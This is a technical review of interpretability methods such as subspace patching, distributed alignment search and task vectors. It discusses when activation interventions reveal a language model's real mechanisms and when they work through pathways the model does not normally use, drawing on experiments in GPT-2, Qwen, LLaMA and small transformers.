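A whole activation contains much more than the task, so a researcher may want to test a single direction within it. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, or within a space spanned by several directions, and leaves the rest as it was. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

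$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{dest}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{dest}})\,v$$

The product $v \cdot a$ measures how far an activation $a$ extends along $v$. The patch replaces the destination run's value along $v$ with the source run's value.

Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). They start with an arbitrary direction, patch along it between many pairs of prompts, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives the answers that a hypothesis predicts. The model's weights don't change. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer, normally measured on new prompts.

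This training rewards only the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can therefore find a direction that works through a part of the model that doesn't normally carry the information. They call this an interpretability illusion.

### A network with three units

A simple example is a network that outputs the same number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

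The first unit is disconnected, which means it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, which means it is zero for every input, but any other value would change the output. The third carries the signal. Suppose the destination input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
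| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction is $(1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. The source activation has a component of $5/\sqrt2$ along it, and the destination activation has a component of $1/\sqrt2$. The patch multiplies the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, by the direction and adds the result, $(2, 2, 0)$, to the destination's hidden units. The difference between the two activations along this direction comes entirely from the first unit, while the patch's effect on the output comes entirely from the second. Patching either of these units alone does not change the output, but patching along the mixed direction gives the same output as patching the third unit, which carries the signal.

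### Name positions in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model finds the right name using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this signal to the residual stream at the last token, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. Earlier research had found that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributes little to the task.

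The researchers trained one direction in that perceptron and one in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Zero means no change, and an average above 100% means that the patch tends to reverse the model's preference.

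| What they patched | Perceptron: decrease | Perceptron: interchange accuracy | Residual stream: decrease | Residual stream: interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

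The perceptron has 3,072 internal values, which a matrix converts into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the internal dimensions are disconnected. The trained direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole perceptron also copies the value along the trained direction, yet it slightly strengthened the right answer. This fits the three-unit example. Patching the whole perceptron gives the dormant part its natural value, which is nearly the same in both sentences, while patching along the mixed direction pushes it to an unusual value.

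The residual stream has no fully disconnected dimensions at that point, so the researchers counted as connected the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to set where they attend. This is an approximation, since other heads use other dimensions, but the trained direction kept most of its effect under this test. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at that token must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass a perceptron, as it does here.

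Overfitting to particular names can't explain the perceptron result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. If a direction works regardless of the layer's weights, its success is not evidence of what the layer learned.

Another possible explanation is that the perceptron contains two real signals about name position that normally cancel out, and that patching along one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. They consider it unlikely because they argue that such directions should exist in almost every perceptron between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those perceptrons took part in the task.

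### The reply by the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full rise, so the third unit would also count as an illusion under this test.

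This figure depends on using the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale the parts. They say that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but it removes the illusion, because the hidden units become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5. The test still fails, now because the network has only one output and so only one connected direction, which means the mixed direction also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. The removal test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the perceptron has up to 768 connected dimensions and a direction's connected part may or may not vary with the names.

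They also argue more generally that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part, because the directions in which inputs make activations vary need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. This is correct, so having such a part is not evidence of an illusion. The stronger evidence of an illusion in GPT-2 is that the effect mostly disappears without that part and that the whole-perceptron patch fails.

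Wu and colleagues also regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, the accuracy was about 4% in the perceptron and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the fractional measure can exaggerate an effect, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% cuts the logit difference by about half but hardly changes the behaviour. GPT-2's average logit difference, however, was about 3.5 before the patch. Reducing that by 46.7% changes the odds for the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial shift even though the top answer stays the same.

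They make a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answer about a landmark from "Paris" to "Rome". That experiment trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that simply returns the source prompt's answer would succeed, so the result is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements in GPT-2, but disagree about whether a direction that works in this way is an artefact or a discovery about the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the answer depends on the claim being made. In the small network, no input produces either $(1, 0, 5)$ or $(3, 2, 1)$. Both states differ from the natural state for an input of 5, $(5, 0, 5)$, only in ways that cancel out in the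 output. These differences don't affect the claim that the hidden layer as a whole determines the output, but they do undermine the claim that the network sends its signal through the first two units.

### Hidden pathways in larger models

Grant and colleagues found that DAS and two other common methods, one of which adds the average difference between two groups of activations, often put a model into states outside its natural distribution. They call this shift pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

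Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure how easily interventions use them. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. The researchers could switch the pathways off after a successful intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

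In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". Researchers added pathways to the model and then trained a DAS direction in it. For three kinds of pathway, which pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of the direction's successful patches got most of their effect from the added pathways. For a fourth kind, which kept each neuron within its usual range and made only the combinations unusual, the share was 6 to 25%. When choosing between "is" and "are", GPT-2 mostly used its normal mechanism, but Qwen 2.5 often did not. High interchange accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a route the model does not normally use, although Wu and colleagues are right that low accuracy is a warning sign.

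These results show what training does when an easy hidden pathway exists, but not how often one exists. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful DAS patches relied on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most important directions. In Qwen, when it had to avoid only a few directions, about 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" appeared to rely on such neurons. However, the check for these neurons caught 80 to 94% of cases involving the first three kinds of added pathway, but at most 2.6% of those involving unusual combinations.

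Moving the search to the residual stream doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a patch to make a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman", a rule that English doesn't have. The patch succeeded in the residual stream by connecting a direction that separates men from women to one that controls the verb. Both directions are natural, but predicting English doesn't require connecting them. The researchers call the combination a parasite feature and treat the mix of disconnected and dormant directions as a special case.

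The second example is harder to recognise because the feature is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry a one. A trained patch changed the answer from 91 to 81, as if it had removed the carry. But deleting the two dimensions the patch used lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components could have hidden a larger loss, but the model doesn't seem to need those dimensions much.

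In both examples, the successful patches used a slightly more flexible method than ordinary DAS, and ordinary DAS was less effective. The researchers also prove that ordinary DAS can find parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

A successful search is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that unrestricted non-linear maps can match almost any network to any algorithm by the standards of causal abstraction. With such maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on sentences with two names in models with random weights. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives some support for that restriction, reporting that as of 2025 nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in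 a pretrained language model. But parasite features show that restricting the search to linear maps is not enough.

### The risk for task-inducing vectors

Most task-inducing vectors come from a much less flexible search. Todd and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, but they averaged each head's output as it was, so they could not rotate the result towards whatever direction worked best. Hendel and colleagues copied a whole residual stream, so they could not choose how to combine parts of it either. In the three-unit network, copying the whole hidden layer gives $(5, 0, 5)$, a state the network reaches on its own. Both kinds of vector also enter the residual stream, which no computation at that position can bypass.

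Adding an average can still activate a pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two classes, A and B, and add the average difference between them to two B inputs. The network then classifies both as A. For one input it uses a unit that is also active for some natural A inputs, but for the other it uses only a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Even when the average difference is correct, adding it to a particular input can produce a combination of values that occurs in neither class.

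Under moderate steering, large language models seem to rarely reach the right answer by a route they don't normally use. When Liu and Chen added average differences to the activations of unmodified models, at most 0.2% of the successes relied on neurons outside their usual range, even with multipliers of up to 5. This is reassuring about vectors like Nadaf's, which are also average differences, but the test covered only choices between two words and has the same blind spot as before.

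Applying a direction with a large multiplier raises the risk that it works by a route the model does not use. Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions in unmodified models, then applied them at up to four times the normal strength in the models with added pathways. On "he" and "she", 31 to 77% of the successes depended mainly on the three more visible kinds of pathway, even though these were absent during training. The researchers had set many of the pathways to switch on just beyond the natural range, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary models. But the results do show that a genuine direction can work by the wrong route when it is too strong. Shih and colleagues used vectors that were much further beyond the natural scale.

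Trained vectors, such as those in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, carry the same risk as DAS, because their training also rewards only the answer. Their advantage over extracted vectors may partly come from routes the model doesn't use when it learns from examples.

### Which checks carry over

The removal test does not work for vectors that researchers add to an activation, because removing the disconnected part does not change the output. In the three-unit network, adding $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives an output of 5, and so does adding $(0, 2, 0)$. The disconnected part matters in subspace patching because it determines how far the patch moves the activation, but with an added vector the researcher sets that distance directly. A dormant direction is therefore enough for an added vector to produce the right answer by a route the model does not use.

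A better test for added vectors is whether the model's own activations vary along them. A researcher can measure how far apart prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled labels lie along the vector. If the two groups hardly differ, the direction is dormant for this task. A vector defined as the difference between the two groups' average activations automatically passes at the layer where it was computed. A trained vector may not pass, and neither may a function vector added before the layers that contain the attention heads it was computed from.

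The comparison with a whole-activation patch still applies to a vector. If the vector works but copying the complete natural state at the same place does not, the vector probably has an effect that the natural state doesn't have there. Shih and colleagues' results show this pattern, although the natural state may have failed only because they copied it at too early a layer.

Closeness to natural activations is not a good check of whether a patch works by a route the model uses. Liu and Chen tested whether distance from the nearest natural activations could identify successes that depended on an added pathway. Two such measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on "he" and "she", where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The successes that depended on the added pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

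Restricting what happens after the intervention worked better. Liu and Chen reran the model while keeping each later perceptron neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the three more visible kinds of pathway, but only 0.39 to 0.70 for unusual combinations in the three larger models. For a task vector, the natural runs could be prompts with correct examples of the same task. Liu and Chen restricted only perceptron neurons at the last token, so the test would also have to restrict attention heads and other token positions.

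Researchers can also remove the direction from runs with real examples, as Sutter and colleagues did with the carry, and compare the loss with that from removing random directions. For trained vectors, they could add a control like the false rule about verbs by training a vector in the same way for a rule that applies to new words but that the model can't learn from examples in its prompt. If that vector also succeeds on new words, a trained antonym vector's success is not evidence that the model uses anything like it when it learns antonyms from examples.

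## Does later computation use the vector as the task's rule requires?

To test whether later computation uses the vector as the task's rule requires, researchers write in a value that the prompt does not imply, vary the input that follows, and check whether each output matches what the rule gives for that value. A patch that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use will usually fail this test, unless that pathway also carries out the whole rule.

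Word tasks rarely have a variable with a known rule. For instance, no answer is correct when a model's activations lie a third of the way from "antonym" to "synonym". The clearest results therefore come from artificial tasks.

### Changing a remembered state

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a walk among eight states. Each state combines one of four regions with one of two phases. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes the region and phase after every move. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to update it step by step.

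They used two sets of rules, from the quaternion and dihedral groups in mathematics, which differ in how some moves change the phase. For example, making the move "T" twice in a row returns to the starting state under the dihedral rules, but returns to the starting region with the opposite phase under the quaternion rules.

For the test, the researchers supplied a correct trace up to some point and edited the residual stream in layer 12 at the phase letter that the trace had just reached. The text itself did not change. If $z$ is the residual stream there, $s$ the true state and $\tilde s$ the state with the same region and the opposite phase, the edit is

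$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average residual stream for a state and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part within a chosen 16-dimensional subspace $U$. A model that uses the edited value should apply the next move to $\tilde s$, although the text still shows $s$.

| Result on new prompts | Quaternion rules | Dihedral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Next phase follows from the edited state | 80% | 91% |
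| The same, after an edit in a random subspace of equal size | about 2% | about 2% |
| Changed move: lead of the phase that fits the actual move over the phase that fits another move | 57 points | 68 points |
| Conflicting continuation: next phase fits the current move | 80% | 90% |

The changed-move control tests whether the edit merely promotes one phase letter. A different move from the same edited state should lead to a different phase, and it usually did.

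The prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins, so the activation at one state may already contain the next phase. In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers therefore copied the activation from a real prompt in which the same state came before a different move, with a different result. The model mostly computed the result of the current move rather than the result from the prompt that supplied the activation.

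A Mistral model with the same training followed the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases. The effect also lasted beyond one step. When the Qwen model wrote its own trace and had made no mistake before the edit, its final answer matched the edited state in 72% of cases under the quaternion rules and 85% under the dihedral rules.

This is strong evidence that later computation uses the phase as the rules require, but it leaves another explanation open. The phase has only two values, and under both sets of rules, reversing the current phase always reverses the next one. The results, including those of both controls, therefore can't distinguish a model that computes with the edited phase from one that reverses whatever answer it would have given. Reversal is the less natural explanation, but testing a variable with three or more values would rule it out.

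Shih and colleagues also traced part of the route from the edited value to the next prediction. Under the quaternion rules, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited letter to the position of the next prediction, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the dihedral rules, blocking any single connection removed at most 24%, and blocking a set of four removed 69%. So a model can store a value in one or two dimensions, as it did here, and still read it through several connections.

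For comparison, they edited the original Qwen model and a version trained only to give final answers. A probe could read the current phase perfectly in both, because the phase was the letter in the text, but after the edit the next phase was right only about half the time. Under the quaternion rules, probes found almost no trace of the next phase in either model, so neither seems to have been able to do the update. The comparison therefore does not isolate the difference between containing information and using it.

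### A function vector in the same model

A function vector can steer the same model, so Shih and colleagues could check whether it works by writing to the same subspace. Because vectors from prompts with examples transferred poorly to this task, the researchers instead averaged the outputs of five attention heads for each phase, over traces under the quaternion rules, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding eight times this difference at the usual place produced the intended next phase in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the edit.

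Only 5.7 to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. The vector was also 2.19 times as long as the edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. The researchers conclude that the function vector does not directly write the value the way the edit does. They leave open whether later layers convert the vector into that value.

The vector may steer only through the part of it that lies in the subspace, and the figures don't rule this out. A random direction would have only about 0.4% of its squared length there (16 of 3,584 dimensions), far less than the vector has. Multiplying 2.19 by 0.254 also suggests that the part of the vector that points along the edit is about 0.56 times as long as the edit. That would move the activation just past the midpoint between the averages for the two phases, which might be enough to change the phase. Deleting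 the part inside the subspace and checking whether the vector still steers would test this explanation.

This function vector represents a phase, whereas the antonym vector is supposed to represent a task. The experiment therefore shows how later computation can use a vector as a rule requires, and how much an equally successful intervention can differ from this, but it doesn't test whether any model stores a task in this way.

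### Mixtures of known tasks

In small transformers, researchers can vary the task itself. Yan and colleagues did this with three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, chains in which each symbol depends on the previous one, and input-output pairs from a linear function. Their intervention experiments used three tasks of each kind, that is, three dice, three chains or three functions.

After enough context, the model's state was roughly the sum of a general average, a vector $\theta_k$ for the task and a vector for the current symbol. With less context, the task part was a mixture of the three task vectors, and the weights closely tracked the probability of each task given the sequence so far. To test whether the model uses these weights, the researchers replaced the task part with a mixture of their own choosing, $\sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k$. For dice and chains, the rule then predicts

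$$P(\text{next}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, P(\text{next} \mid \text{task } k,\ \text{current symbol})$$

Suppose three dice show a six 10%, 40% and 20% of the time. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on these dice should make the model assign a six a probability of 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.21, whatever the earlier rolls were.

The comparison of extraction recipes showed that the outputs for chains move most of the way to the predicted values. The other two kinds of sequence gave similar results. The KL divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice, and the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1 for linear functions. In a control for chains, the researchers kept the vectors in the same plane but assigned them to the wrong tasks or rotated them. The distance to the predicted values remained at 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct vectors, so the effect depends on where in the plane the vector lies.

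This is close to the ideal test, because the written mixture need not match the sequence and the rule fixes a full set of next-symbol probabilities for each current symbol. But it doesn't show whether the vector holds the parameters of one task or the weights of several stored tasks. Similarly, someone undecided between two dice would make the same prediction for the next roll as someone certain of a third die with intermediate probabilities.

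A removal experiment favours the explanation that the model stores tasks. Yan and colleagues trained more models on three common tasks and many rare ones, then tested them on the common tasks and on new ones. They removed either the subspace of the common tasks' vectors or a second subspace orthogonal to it, chosen for its effect on rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit from context the models lost. A loss above 100% means they did worse than without context.

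| Subspace removed | Tested on | Dice | Chains | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | Common tasks | 211% | 132% | 84% |
| Task vectors | New tasks | 12% | 13% | −1% |
| Second subspace | Common tasks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Second subspace | New tasks | 96% | 100% | 85% |

Removing random subspaces of the same size as the second one reduced performance by only 2 to 3%. These models therefore recognise familiar tasks through the task vectors but learn new ones mainly through something else, which a researcher who extracted only the task vectors would miss.

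### Patching a task into another sequence

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested the separation of task and query directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains with ten possible symbols. In models that had memorised the chains, the second attention layer averaged information about neighbouring pairs of symbols over the whole sequence. This average was the task signal, and the last multilayer perceptron combined it with the current symbol to predict the next one.

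The researchers recorded the task signal on a sequence from chain A and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain B. Suppose the sequence from A ends in symbol 5 and the one from B ends in symbol 3. There are three main possibilities:

- If the patch has no effect, the model predicts what follows 3 in chain B.
- If the patch carries over the old prediction, the model predicts what follows 5 in chain A.
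- If the patch carries only the task, the model predicts what follows 3 in chain A.

The model's probabilities were close to those of an exact predictor that inferred the chain from the first sequence and took the current symbol from the second, which matches the third possibility. Neither sequence alone implies that prediction, and the patch used a signal the model had produced itself, without scaling it. The result is therefore good evidence that later computation uses the signal as the task's rule requires. It is also good evidence for the split that Hendel and colleagues proposed between learning a task and applying it. A separate decoding test suggested that the signal represents which chain is likely rather than how often each pair of symbols occurred.

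However, Gibson and colleagues found this mechanism only in models that memorise. When training included more than about 94 chains, the models first developed an induction head instead, which uses the sequence itself rather than a summary of the task. Some models switched to memorising with further training, but the researchers estimate that this stops happening above about 7,000 chains. A transformer can therefore learn well from context without forming a task vector.

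### When a vector forms

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* mainly studies linear functions $y = w \cdot x$, whose weights $w$ vary continuously, so a model can't store every possible task. The researchers took a vector from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run with only a new $x$. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The right answer depends on both $w$ and the new $x$, so the later computation must have used the vector much as the rule requires. This is evidence that a vector can hold a task's parameters, at least in a small model with a simple task.

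The result depended heavily on the set-up. Vectors formed only when the prompt began with a special placeholder and had no token between inputs and outputs. The study found no sign of them when an arrow-like token separated inputs from outputs, as in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues. It suggests that the arrow already has a meaning for a pretrained language model but not for one trained from scratch. Vectors were clearest just before further examples stopped helping, and weakened after that.

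Depth also mattered. Eight-layer models with ordinary training did the tasks well from examples but did little better than guessing from an inserted vector. When the researchers added a training objective that rewarded correct answers from an inserted vector, the vectors worked about as well as the examples, provided they were taken from a middle or late layer. If no single vector works, the model may still be applying the right rule to information spread over several layers or positions.

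### Tests in pretrained language models

Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 12 pretrained large language models with up to 8 billion parameters. With more examples of a familiar word task, a model's state moved towards that task's vector. For versions with an unnatural change to the input or answer, the state stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar tasks' vectors. But random directions in such large spaces are also nearly at right angles to each other. The researchers describe this evidence as observational; they did not set the mixture in these models and check the output.

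An approximate version of that test doesn't need an exact predictor. Suppose that, given "empty", a model answers "full" 80% of the time after antonym examples and "vide" 70% of the time after English-to-French examples. If the task vectors combine as they do in the small models, an equal mixture of the two should make the model answer "full" 40% and "vide" 35% of the time.

The month shifts in *The Imposters Among Us* follow a known rule, but the researchers extracted a separate vector for each shift and did not edit one into another. Todd and colleagues came closer to an edit when they used vector arithmetic to produce a vector for the capital of the last country in a list. The arithmetic replaces "first" with "last" and keeps "capital", which works if each vector is the sum of a part for the list position and a part for the operation. GPT-J was 60% accurate with this vector, so later layers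 often used the two parts together as intended, because the capital of any other country in the list would be wrong. But the arithmetic mostly failed with antonyms and French translation, so the sum isn't a general format for combined tasks. The model's errors would help explain these failures. An antonym of the first word would show that the change of position had failed, and a copy of the last word would show that the operation had failed.

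Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether an operation can transfer from one set of symbols to another. The sets were the integers 0 to 15, the letters "a" to "p" and the 16 four-digit binary strings. The operations were to give the next item, the previous item or the item in the mirrored position, such as 12 for 3. In one test, Shan subtracted the activations for "next" on the number 3 from those for "previous" and added the difference to a prompt that asked for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the operation, the answer should move from "j" towards "h".

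Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations and the success criteria in advance, and used separate data for choosing the layers and confirming the results. The model was an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Five combinations passed the first stage and three passed the second, but only one passed both. It changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one of the two wordings. In the second stage, the difference vector for this combination moved the answers 55% of the way to those of a real "previous" prompt. Random directions of equal length moved them only about 3%, but difference vectors for the wrong operation moved them 29%, so about half the effect was not specific to the operation.

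In the second stage, the model did the tasks reliably enough to be tested in only six combinations, so the single success is a better result than one in 36 suggests. But the opposite change, from "previous" to "next", failed in both of its second-stage tests, and a difference that represents an operation should work in both directions. The difference could also carry a general signal for a smaller number or an earlier letter. Testing the ends of the sequence would distinguish these explanations, since the number before 0 in this task is 15, which is larger. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got identical results, which makes a programming error less likely but adds no new data or models.

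### Rules that a single vector fails to carry

A theory of task vectors is more convincing if it correctly predicts where they fail. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives such a prediction from its conjecture that an inserted vector acts like one example. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, let that example have input $a$ and output $b$, each a weighted sum over the real examples. One step of gradient descent from zero then gives the estimate

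$$W \propto b\,a^\top, \qquad Wx \propto (a \cdot x)\,b$$

so every prediction is a multiple of $b$. Now take a task that works in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. It requires $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $b$, which is possible only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

The study tested two-way tasks in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ten examples per prompt:

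| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Copying letters | – | – | 98% | 100% |
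| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The vector fails most clearly on the task of changing a letter's case. The model solved every item from examples, but with the vector it usually produced the right letter, often in the wrong case. The two-way tasks for past tense and French are less informative because the model did poorly on them even with examples. The study explains the success on copying as an instance of $y = x$ and the success on antonyms as an instance of $y = -x$.

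The mathematics does not explain the observed failures well. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, a task vector couldn't produce 26 different capital letters, yet it gets 91% of them right in the one-way task. The model must be using knowledge in its weights that the simplified transformer lacks. For the same reason, treating antonyms as $y = -x$ doesn't explain how one vector works for many unrelated pairs.

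The trigger account explains this pattern more simply. LLaMA probably has a stored procedure for antonyms, which is already a two-way task, but may have none for switching a word's case in either direction. The vector could then select "uppercase" or "lowercase" but not a rule that depends on the query. Inserting several vectors into prompts that also contained examples helped only slightly. With four examples, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 67% on the two-way tasks without a vector, 70% with one at the last arrow and 73% with one at every arrow.

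A model is also unlikely to have a stored procedure for sorting items by an unfamiliar rule. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA prompts such as "wkc->0, fezffgghijk->1", where the label is 1 if the string has more than five letters. No single example reveals the cut-off. They compared a task vector, taken from the end of the prompt and averaged over many prompts, with a set of "rule vectors", the activations at each example's answer. They inserted the rule vectors into prompts with random answers.

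| Rule for the label 1 | Real examples | Task vector | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters ("a" and "b" only) | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| More than five letters (any letters) | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit of 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number at least as large as the first (8 examples) | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| The same rule (16 examples) | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In most rows, the rule vectors recovered at least about half of the accuracy gain over guessing that the examples provide, and the single vector usually recovered less. Zheng and colleagues state that the rule vectors did better in all these tasks, but they did not in the digit task. They also conclude that no task vector exists for such rules, but that claim is too strong given accuracies of up to 62%.

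The rule vectors may also work without giving the model a rule. Each one contains information about an example's input and its answer, so inserting all of them may just restore the examples. To test for something more abstract, the researchers removed information about string length from the vectors. This lowered accuracy sharply in early layers but very little in the middle layers, where the patch works best. They take this as a sign that the vectors already hold an abstract form of the rule in those middle layers. But their method removes only the information that a linear projection can capture, so the lengths may have remained in another form.

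Editing the cut-off would test this more directly. A researcher could look for a direction that separates prompts with a cut-off of three letters from prompts with a cut-off of five, then move the activations along it. If the model computes with the cut-off, its labels for strings of four and five letters should change from 0 to 1, while its labels for shorter and longer strings should stay the same.
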